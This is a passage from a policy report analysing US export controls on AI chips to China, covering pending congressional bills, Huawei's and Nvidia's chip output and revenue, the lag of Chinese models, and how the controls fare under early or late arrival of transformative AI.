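Trump's H200 announcement followed within days, and Mast responded with the AI Overwatch Act. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, endorsed a post claiming that the bill would constrain Trump. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee still approved it in January, by 42 to 2. Mast said he had based his revised text partly on "technical assistance" from the administration. Darrell Issa, a Republican who voted present, warned that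 Congress "is not a good regulator" and wanted the review moved to the start of the licensing process to avoid delays. The same committee approved the Chip Security Act in March by 42 to 0.

By mid-July all three bills were in a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a press report reprinted on Senator Jim Banks' website. Beijing objected that week, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Senate Democrats had already blocked debate on the whole defence bill on 14 July because of the Iran war and the bill's cost, so the delay that followed had little to do with chips.

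The White House still had not taken a public position in November. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the White House had added provisions on Chinese use of offshore data centres to the Overwatch Act, and that officials had given technical feedback on the Match Act without endorsing it.

### How long the bans would last

Reports disagree about how long the Overwatch ban on Blackwell-class chips would last. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said in January that it would last at least two years, and Eastland now says at least 18 months. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) calls the ban in the revised bill permanent.

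The June text suggests how these accounts could be consistent. Its ban has no end date, but 24 months after the Commerce Department submits its strategy, BIS may change the technical limits that define a restricted chip. It could then raise the limit above the B200's TPP of about 36,000, provided that it found no harm to national security, consulted Congress and won a majority vote among the agencies that review export licences. The ban would be permanent unless a later administration relaxed it. The Senate version reportedly cut the wait from 24 months to 18.

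| Provision | Period | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE Chips Act: refusal of better chips | 30 months | June 2028, if enacted in December 2025 |
| Overwatch, June text: fixed limits | 24 months from the strategy | December 2028, if submitted in December 2026 |
| Overwatch, Senate version | 18 months | June 2028, counted from December 2026 |
| Match Act: time for allies to act | 150 days | May 2027, if enacted in December 2026 |

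A ban until mid-2028 would cover the dates when the most bullish forecasters expect an automated AI researcher. But it could end more than two years before the Metaculus median date for general AI, November 2030. Someone who expected transformative AI around 2030 would not want sales to resume in 2028, because chips sold then would still be in use around 2030. If the ban periods of 18 to 30 months are read as forecasts, they imply that denial matters mostly in the next two years.

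There are simpler explanations. Lawmakers may only want China to stay a generation or two behind, and Blackwell chips will be more than three years old by mid-2028. All the bans would also last through most of Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. That would fit an aim of restraining a president who had just approved the H200, whatever the sponsors thought about AI timelines.

Much of the Match Act's benefit would come after 2028, because a chipmaking machine that China cannot buy in 2027 would have made chips for many years. The act's sponsors seem to expect Chinese chip production to matter well into the 2030s.

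### What moved Congress

Lawmakers of both parties supported tighter controls long before the autumn of 2026. The Senate passed the Gain AI Act in 2025, but the White House and Nvidia had enough influence to get it removed during that year's negotiations. The committee votes of early 2026 were nearly unanimous, and this time the bills survived the negotiations.

The scandal had weakened Nvidia, the bills' main corporate opponent. Banks and Warren cited the scandal in November when they called for the Overwatch Act, and Ricketts cited Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed when he called for the Match Act. The election on 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Hakeem Jeffries, in line to become House speaker, promised to work for the chip provisions, and the current speaker, Republican Mike Johnson, also supported adding restrictions. If the White House expected tougher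 bills from the next Congress, it had a reason to settle for these.

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence act because he wants money for the military and the Iran war (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). Part of the Overwatch Act matches Trump's own position, since he has repeatedly backed keeping Blackwell chips from China. In the same report, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

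Forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI closer during the same weeks, so the timing doesn't rule out that the forecasts influenced Congress. But the sponsors talked about smuggling, espionage and military power. When Senator Jim Banks secured the Overwatch Act's place in the Senate bill in July, he described a race whose winner would "determine the future of global military superiority" (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). That shows he thinks AI matters greatly to the military balance, but he gave no date. The Senate version's cut from 24 months to 18 also came before the scandal and the autumn forecasts, and it looks more like a concession to win votes than a new estimate of when AI will matter most.

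## What the cases show about each strategy's claims

Including the chip bills, this report has six cases for judging technology denial and the market-share strategy. The table shows where each case stood in early December 2026. None of the six policies gives a date for transformative AI, so the last column shows the period over which each would have to work.

| Case | What Washington controlled or promoted | Main conditions | Result so far | Time horizon implied |
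|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | AI chips worldwide and the weights of closed models | Caps for about 120 countries, nearly free access for 18 allies | BIS never enforced it | Three years, as the caps ran only through 2027 |
| H20 licences | An inference chip for China | Ban in April 2025, then licences with an expected 15% revenue share | About $60 million of licensed sales | Many years, for dependence to build up |
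| H200 licences | An older training chip for China | Case-by-case review, 50% volume cap, 25% duty | $2.4 billion of licensed sales in one quarter, then a halt | Many years, for the same reason |
| Export of the AI stack | Chips for the Gulf and complete AI systems for other countries | Security terms for each country; no Chinese models in the packages | Large chip deals in the Gulf; 33 packages but no publicly known sale | A decade or more |
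| Offshore computing rule | Chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Licence above 12 million TPP per data centre | In force since 19 November 2026; effect depends on licensing | Immediate, with no end date |
| Chip bills | Powerful chips for China, chip tracking and chipmaking machines | Review by Congress, bans, pressure on allies | Not yet law | About two years for chips, into the 2030s for machines |

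The H20 and H200 cases are the only ones that could show what happens when American companies sell AI chips to China, but they are a poor test because Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 and kept out most of the H200s. The market-share strategy's prediction is about developers who can buy American chips freely and expect to keep doing so. Chinese developers have not been in that position since the first broad controls of October 2022. The low sales therefore don't show that the strategy would fail if China cooperated. Better evidence on both strategies comes from the Chinese chip market as a whole, Nvidia's accounts and the models that Chinese developers have released.

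### How many AI chips China can make

Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, according to estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI. Its figures for Nvidia are 4.5 million and 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI converts each company's 2026 output into the number of H100s with the same total processing performance (TPP):

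Huawei: 1.5 million chips ≈ 880,000 H100s

Nvidia: 5.9 million chips ≈ 23 million H100s

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 chips in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is four times that, though Kessler was making a forecast and Huawei had large stocks of foreign parts to draw on. If Epoch AI is right, the 879,000 chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 had about as much computing power as Huawei's whole 2025 output. That is still a large addition, but much smaller relative to Huawei's output than Kessler's figure would suggest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

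Memory limits Huawei's output more than anything else. AI chips normally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate production, and Washington tightened controls on HBM sales to China in December 2024. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by working out how much memory the company could find:

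| Chip | Source of its memory | Estimated number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips use foreign HBM, but they provide roughly 44% of the computing power because a 910C is more powerful than a 950, which has about half the computing power of an H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026. The company will then need Chinese or smuggled HBM, or will have to sell more chips like the 950PR, whose memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB a second is less than half that of an H20.

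Chinese HBM is still scarce. In late November, Downing reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) that no Chinese company was yet making it in volume. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high. Epoch AI expects supply to grow quickly, reducing Nvidia's lead in usable HBM from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But by then Nvidia will also get about nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would still produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia (11 × 9 = 99).

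Manufacturing is another limit. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet machines, and its best process in mass production fits half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. JP Morgan estimates that turning a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor takes about eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. TSMC needs about three months for a similar process.

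Despite these limits, Chinese suppliers now sell most of the AI chips in their home market. The market research firm IDC counted about 2 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026 (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap*). Nvidia had 34% of the market, Huawei 28%, Alibaba's chip unit 7%, and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, 5%. TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*).

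Huang has said that Nvidia's share fell to zero, but IDC attributed 678,000 chips to the company. Huang was probably thinking of Nvidia's main data-centre chips, and IDC does not say which products it counted. Few of those 678,000 chips can have been licensed H200s, because exports were minimal until July. Weaker cards that need no licence could explain much of the number, and smuggled chips may explain some of it.

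### Nvidia's software and Chinese developers

Leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still depend on Nvidia chips to train their models and use Chinese chips mainly for inference, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete the run and went back to Nvidia.

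Chinese buyers also pay a lot for Nvidia's products. By the end of October 2026, an H200 cost about 750,000 yuan on the unofficial market, including its share of the server. Huawei was quoting a little over 250,000 yuan for its 950DT in September, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. The H200 cost about three times as much for twice the computing power and a fifth more memory bandwidth. The server hardware included in the H200's price and the chip's scarcity explain some of the difference. Buyers are probably also paying for software that already works, since Epoch AI considers Huawei's programming system far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

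The dependence that Lutnick wanted to preserve is real, at least in training. But it has lasted through four years in which Nvidia could not legally sell its best chips to China, and through more than a year in which it sold few of the weaker chips designed for Chinese data centres. Developers kept using CUDA on older chips, smuggled chips and chips they rented abroad. The dependence can evidently survive a few years without large new sales. It is much less certain to survive ten, because the old chips will wear out and the offshore computing rule will make renting harder.

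Nvidia is losing market share in China mainly in inference. IDC found that shipments of GPUs in China fell 26% in the first half of 2026, while those of other AI chips rose by almost 80% and overtook them. Inference is easier to move to a new chip than training, because engineers adapt a finished model once and can then run it for months, whereas researchers training models change their code constantly and need every tool to work. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

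American export controls only partly explain the shift. TrendForce expects chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves to take 23% of the market in 2026. Although Google and Amazon can buy anything Nvidia makes, they also design their own AI chips, because a company that runs similar models on a huge scale can save money with a chip built for that work. Alibaba and Baidu would probably have designed their own chips even without export controls.

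The best argument for having sold the H20 is that sales might have slowed the move to Chinese chips, since the H20 was good at inference and ran the software developers already had. No one has published a count of developers who have moved their work to Huawei, so the size of any effect is unknown.

### Huawei's customers and Chinese chipmaking

Chinese customers buy from Huawei when they cannot buy from Nvidia. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia had about 64% of the market by number of chips in the first half of 2025. A year later, its shipments had fallen by about 530,000 chips, while Huawei's had risen by up to 270,000 and smaller Chinese companies had also gained.

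Even so, selling H200s in 2026 would not necessarily have reduced the number of chips Huawei sold, because Huawei already had more demand than it could meet. The Standard reports that Huawei raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20% to 50% within two months as memory became more expensive. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, gave ByteDance chips that it had set aside for its own use. In such a market, if ByteDance buys H200s instead of Huawei's Ascend chips, another Chinese company buys the Ascend chips, perhaps for a little less.

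A lower price would cost Huawei some revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, so prices 20% lower would cost it $2.4 billion. That loss would be significant, but the third phase of China's national chip fund, set up in 2024, has about $47 billion. Huawei is also limited mainly by its access to HBM and the best chipmaking machines, which it cannot freely buy at any price, so lower revenue would do little to change how many chips it can make in the next year or two.

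Chinese chip production also grew while Nvidia was still selling in China. In 2024, when the H20 needed no licence, about a million Nvidia chips legally reached Chinese customers and Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910Bs, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei's output then quadrupled in 2025. H20 sales may have slowed this growth but did not stop it. Chinese buyers knew after 2022 that Washington could cut them off, so they had reason to try a domestic supplier even during a year of open sales.

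American sales would hurt Huawei more once it could make more chips than its customers wanted, because an imported chip could then replace one Huawei would have sold. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028, so Huawei may reach that point towards the end of the decade. Supporters of the market-share strategy therefore have a better case for sales in 2030 than in 2026. But by then Beijing would also need American chips less and could more easily refuse them.

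### Nvidia's revenue and American research

Nvidia has grown extremely fast almost without China. Its revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, up 106% on a year earlier, and $115.8 billion in the quarter to October, up 103%. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China made up about 2% of the October figure. The company's results for that quarter, which Nvidia published on 17 November, also show how little its research depends on such sales:

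| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8 billion |
| Operating expenses, including research, sales and administration | $9.2 billion |
| Operating income | $77.5 billion |
| Share purchases and dividends | $28.1 billion |
| Licensed sales to China | $2.4 billion |

At Nvidia's average gross margin of about 75%, the Chinese sales would have brought in $1.8 billion after production costs, and less if Nvidia bore some of the 25% duty. That could pay for a good deal of research, but Nvidia could also fund that research by buying back fewer shares. It gave its shareholders three times as much as it spent on research, sales and administration combined.

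Huang makes this argument about a larger market. He estimates China's AI chip market at $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter. Winning all of it would raise Nvidia's current revenue by about 11%, which would matter to investors but would not remove any obvious limit on research. The argument was a little stronger in early 2025, when Nvidia was smaller and H20 sales made up about a tenth of its quarterly revenue.

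Nvidia's growth depends more on its suppliers than on sales to China. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said in November that demand still exceeded supply, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* in Tom's Hardware. The company had promised to buy $390 billion worth of components and factory capacity, and it forecast $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing products to China. While supply is limited, making chips for China partly reduces the number available to other customers.

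The revenue argument applies better to companies that rely more on China than Nvidia does, such as ASML. It could also apply to Nvidia if spending on American data centres collapsed, because the company would then have spare factory capacity and might cut research to protect its profits. Neither condition holds in 2026, and this is the weakest of the three arguments for selling chips to China.

### Whether a shortage of chips holds back Chinese developers

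Chinese developers have repeatedly said that they lack computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, it wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. A month later Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could devote huge amounts to research. He saw at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years.

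Developers have some reason to exaggerate their shortage of chips, since it is a convenient excuse for a weaker model. But they also behave as if they were short of chips, paying very high prices and accepting the legal risks of smuggled ones.

Estimates of computing power support what advocates of denial say. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips, finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025 and that their share had fallen.

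The difference also shows at single sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes the Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, which has Ascend chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. At 40% of peak speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about five weeks at Horinger and two or three days at Colossus 2. The gap in practice is probably wider, because Huawei's less mature software leaves more of its chips' capacity idle.

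Yet the best Chinese models are not far behind. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, the best of which are Chinese, trailed the leading closed ones by about four months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months. Opponents of export controls can reasonably ask what the controls have achieved if the result is a delay of less than a year.

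A simple calculation suggests that the lag is shorter than the difference in computing power would lead one to expect. Suppose each country's *effective* computing power, which grows with better methods as well as more chips, increases tenfold a year. This is a round number for illustration. A country with a tenth as much as its rival would then be a year behind, and in general:

Lag in years = log₁₀(ratio of computing power)

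Shares of 72% and 10% of the world's computing power give a ratio of 7.2 and an expected lag of 0.86 years, or about ten months. A four-month lag would correspond to a ratio of only 2.2, and a seven-month lag to 3.8. National totals are a rough guide to what one laboratory can use, so the calculation cannot establish the effect of the controls. But it gives reason to look for other things that help Chinese developers keep up.

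A developer can copy a better model by training its own on that model's answers. This method, called distillation, needs much less computing power than finding out how to produce those answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Chinese developers can also read American research and skip experiments that failed elsewhere.

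Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from a London think tank, argues that controls on chips alone will largely fail because developers can improve models without more hardware. Its main example is DeepSeek. It also accepts that the controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) adds that scarcity probably encouraged many of the methods that Chinese developers have published. These methods help Chinese developers, but American developers can apply them too, on far more chips, so publishing them may narrow the gap only for a while.

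Chinese companies also had more American chips than the rules were meant to allow. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies rented additional chips abroad. The short lag therefore resulted from controls with large gaps, and is weak evidence of what better enforcement would do.

For these reasons, a lag of a few months does not show whether the controls have worked. Without them, Chinese developers might have caught up or taken the lead, or they might be just as far behind for other reasons. Settling the question would require knowing how good Chinese models would be if their developers could buy any chip they liked, which nobody can observe.

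Training on Chinese chips is possible but not yet common for the best models. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has trained one with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. A successful run shows that the chips can train such a model, but not how many attempts failed, how long the engineers needed or whether they could have made a better model on Nvidia's hardware.

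The lag between models also doesn't measure how many copies each country can run after training. A country with a tenth of its rival's computing power may build a model almost as good and still run far fewer copies of it. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices and weaker demand for paid software in China explain part of that gap, but Lin's complaint about serving customers suggests that the chip shortage also contributes. The number of copies would matter most if they worked as automated researchers.

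### Whether denial lasts

Chinese companies are quickly replacing American AI chips. According to TrendForce, chips from Chinese suppliers and chips designed by internet companies for their own use together had 66% of China's AI server market in 2025 and will have 79% in 2026. Hugging Face notes that American export controls have coincided with faster Chinese chip production.

It is much harder to say how much of this the controls caused. Beijing would probably have pursued substitution anyway. It set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls on AI chips, and in 2025 and 2026 it blocked many of the American chips that Washington was willing to sell. But the American controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to go along with substitution. Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to put up with Huawei's immature software while they could rely on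 Nvidia, and they became useful test customers once they could not.

Replacing Nvidia also moved China's dependence to other foreign suppliers instead of ending it. Investigators who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei's rapid growth that year therefore relied heavily on parts that American controls were supposed to keep from it. Once those parts run out, Huawei has to rely on SMIC's factories and Chinese memory makers, which trail their foreign rivals by much more than Huawei's chip designers do.

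In *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, Miller (2025) proposes judging the controls by China's ability to make chips, the quality of its models and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. The controls look far more effective at limiting China's chipmaking than the quality of its models. They also seem to have limited China's sales of infrastructure abroad, since Huawei cannot fully meet demand in China.

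How long this lasts depends partly on how large the best training runs become. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to compete, not as much total computing power as America. It estimates that China could assemble clusters of 100,000 chips, and perhaps several hundred thousand, by combining smuggled, downgraded and domestic ones. By 2030, however, it projects that a single leading model will need millions of chips, too many to collect this way. If that is right, denial could hold China back more in 2030 than it does now. The argument weakens if developers find a way to make leading models without ever-larger clusters.

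Epoch AI also expects the controls to keep working for the rest of the decade. It forecasts that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, even if Huawei keeps to its plans. Huawei has sometimes moved faster than planned. In September 2026, it moved the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of 2027. But an earlier launch does not give Huawei more memory or better chipmaking machines, so it may do little to increase the number of chips the company can deliver.

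The controls on chipmaking machines have lasted longest. SMIC still has no extreme-ultraviolet machines seven years after the Dutch government first stopped ASML from selling them to China, and Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own before 2030. Huawei's main alternative is to stack layers of circuits, which it plans to do in its AI chips from 2030. CSIS reported a much more ambitious plan for Huawei to make 5-nanometre chips with its own extreme-ultraviolet machine by 2026, and in volume by 2027. As of September 2026, SMIC's best process in mass production was still a 7-nanometre one that uses the older machines.

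## Which strategy holds up under early, middle and late arrival

Export controls have left China with far fewer AI chips than the United States, although its best models trail the American ones by only a few months. Officials have to decide whether to keep the controls without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. Some of the people who shaped the policy had a particular arrival date in mind, while others insisted that their policy made sense whenever it arrived.

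### What advocates have said about dates

In 2021 and 2022, the Biden officials who designed the first controls expected AI models to quickly get much better as developers used more computing power. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council, described their thinking in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. Some officials were certain of the improvement, while McGuire thought it a strong possibility, but all of them believed the controls would be worthwhile "no matter what".

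Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, similarly said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", because the same chips are useful for work on nuclear weapons and cryptography. But Buchanan did expect AGI soon, and told Ezra Klein in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* that the Biden team had been laying a foundation for AGI, which it expected to arrive after it left office.

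Others in Washington relied more heavily on AGI arriving early. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT came out: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also argued for controls while predicting early arrival. He thought "super powerful AI" could emerge by 2026 or 2027, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. In a 2024 essay he proposed that a group of allied countries expand their own AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that accept democracy. Amodei has a commercial interest in the controls because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. The International Center for Law & Economics contrasts him with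 Ben Thompson, who writes the Stratechery newsletter and doubts that controls would keep working if AI took a decade or more to advance that far.

Trump's advisers argued from the opposite forecast. In August 2025, a few weeks after the administration reversed its H20 ban, David Sacks wrote that predictions of a "rapid take-off" to AGI had been wrong. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that he thought competition between five major American companies had made it unlikely that one model would dominate. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints his full post, which adds that the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant the world would run on American technology.

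Sacks's evidence showed that five companies had similar scores, but it didn't show how fast they were all improving. Companies can stay close together and still reach transformative AI within a few years. All five were American and could buy the best chips, so their similar scores are weak evidence of how a Chinese company would do without those chips. Sacks wrote that the situation could change. Fourteen months later, METR found that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic.

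The administration's views have since shifted too. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described the officials who most wanted to speed up AI as losing influence and predicted a push for wider export controls.

### Eight possible futures

Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, tried to set out the assumptions behind such arguments. Their article in Foreign Affairs, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asks three questions:

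1. Will AI progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or will it level off for an extended period?
2. Will rivals find it easy or hard to catch up with a breakthrough?
3. Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or is it concentrating on using and copying what already exists?

Two answers to each question give eight possible futures, which Sullivan and Feldman call worlds.

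| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Advice on export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten them as far as officials can enforce them |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | None given; protect American computing and share AI selectively with allies |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Useless if China has good chips of its own; otherwise some help in buying time |
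| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | None given; spread American systems before China spreads its own |
| Five | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Keep them to slow China, without hindering sales to other countries |
| Six | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | None given; offer partners access and keep the critical parts at home |
| Seven | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Little benefit, and possibly harmful in extreme cases |
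| Eight | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | None given; make American and allied systems the usual choice worldwide |

Sullivan and Feldman give advice on export controls only for the four worlds in which China races. The controls still have a purpose in the other four. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence, and it would then use whatever chips it already had.

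Their advice depends more on how easily China could catch up than on whether superintelligence is possible. They would keep controls if catching up is hard, both with superintelligence (World One) and without it (World Five), but they see much less use for controls in either case if catching up is easy.

The evidence on catching up is mixed. In a CNN (2026) interview, Sullivan said that many people, including the heads of major American AI companies, believe the world is in World One. But he said that Chinese companies can follow an American model quickly through distillation, and he called a future in which catching up is easy "totally credible". The short lag between the best American and Chinese models supports this second view. Chips are much harder to copy, and a developer that has copied a model still needs them to run it for many users. Sullivan and Feldman also distinguish models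 from the hardware behind them. A laboratory that wants one good model may therefore catch up easily, while a country that wants millions of copies working at once may struggle to get enough chips.

It is also unclear whether China is racing. Transformer points out that China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the government has not pooled the country's computing power for one large project. Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but they spend far less than their American competitors. The chip shortage may be part of the reason. If so, selling China more chips could encourage it to race.

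The framework's first question covers how far AI will go but not when, so World One could arrive in 2028 or in 2045. The right chip policy would differ greatly between those years, because China could build a strong chip industry in the meantime and turn World One into World Three. AI could also be transformative even if it levels off. Sullivan and Feldman expect impressive military and economic uses without superintelligence, and those uses could arrive soon.

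### If superintelligence is not near

In February 2026 the Brookings Institution published a commentary, *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen...* (2026), which used Sullivan and Feldman's framework to defend the H200 sales. It makes a conditional claim and a factual one:

- **Conditional:** if superintelligence is not close, strict controls on the best chips make less sense, because they cut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese suppliers.
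- **Factual:** superintelligence is not close, because the method of making models better by adding data and computing power "seems to have hit a wall".

Results since then count against the factual claim that progress had stopped. METR measured faster progress at Anthropic over a year that includes the months just before the commentary appeared, and forecasters have moved their dates closer. Neither development shows that superintelligence is near, and METR studied only one company.

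The conditional claim could still be true, and it matters to anyone who expects a long wait. To support it, the commentary cites capable Chinese models, including one that Zhipu built entirely on Chinese chips. It also cites research by James Lewis of CSIS on earlier export controls that backfired.

Sullivan and Feldman's framework does not support the conditional, though. They would keep controls in World Five, which has no superintelligence, because catching up is hard and China is racing. Brookings' conclusion better fits World Seven, where rivals can copy each breakthrough. Reaching that conclusion requires showing that controls no longer slow China down, which is a separate question from whether superintelligence is near.

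The conditional also assumes that American companies would win back the Chinese market if Washington let them. According to the commentary, China approved imports with conditions meant to continue its drive for self-reliance. The Chinese government has since kept most H200s out of the mainland, so relaxing American controls has returned only a small part of the market.

### How soon a decision takes effect

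An export decision can change the outcome only if it affects AI systems before transformative AI arrives. How long a decision takes to affect them depends on what Washington controls.

Suppose Washington blocks a Chinese company from buying chips in December 2026. The company would have needed roughly six to twelve months to receive and install them, and another six to eighteen months to develop and train a model on them. The block would therefore hold back models due between late 2027 and mid-2029. It would affect inference sooner, because a company can run existing models on new chips once they are installed.

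Controls on chipmaking machines take longer to work than controls on chips, because a factory has to install the machines and make chips before anyone can train a model. The 2019 Dutch ban on ASML's best machines did not clearly limit Chinese AI chips until around 2023. Controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip-design software probably fall between the two.

| Decision in December 2026 | Approximate first effect on Chinese AI | How long the effect could last |
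|---|---|---|
| Cut off rented chips | Immediately | Until the customer finds other chips |
| Refuse chips for inference | Mid to late 2027 | Several years, the working life of a chip |
| Refuse chips for training | Late 2027 to mid-2029 | Several years |
| Refuse chipmaking machines | Around 2031 | Well into the 2030s |

These delays weaken the case for selling chips now and stopping if AI suddenly becomes dangerous. McGuire points out that stopping sales would take a few years to have its full effect, because China would keep using the chips it already had. He thinks the controls become more restrictive over time, as training a leading model takes more computing power.

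The benefits of selling to China come slowly too. Imported chips would take few customers from Huawei until its memory shortage eases. Sales in 2026 would therefore add to China's computing power by 2028 but might not hold Huawei back much until around 2030.

### The argument that chip policy hardly matters

A sceptic can use these delays to argue that chip policy matters little on any timeline. If transformative AI arrives within two or three years, it will run on chips from factories that already exist, so a new policy comes too late. If it arrives slowly, countries will benefit mainly by using AI well, whoever makes the chips. Buyers will also find ways to get chips to wherever using them is most profitable, so a ban raises the price like a tax without stopping the trade.

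Other writers support the part of this argument about slow arrival. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026) cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries gain wealth and power mainly by using a new technology throughout their economies rather than having it first. Buchanan makes a similar point about armies, although he supports the controls. Britain and France invented the tank, but Germany made better use of it at the start of the Second World War. He says that a lead in computing power only gives the United States time, which is worth nothing unless the government uses it to put AI to work.

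The part about early arrival does not distinguish factories from finished chips. A new factory takes years to build, but the US government can decide every month which countries may buy the chips that existing factories make. Those decisions affect AI systems within one or two years, soon enough to matter if arrival comes in 2029, and perhaps even in 2028.

The argument also leaves out the years between an early and a late arrival. If transformative AI comes in the early 2030s, chips sold in the next few years will still be running, and chipmaking machines sold now will be producing more. A ban that works like a tax, by raising prices, can still matter a great deal then. The unofficial price of H200 servers in China roughly tripled in the year to October 2026, so a buyer with a fixed budget could buy only about a third as many.

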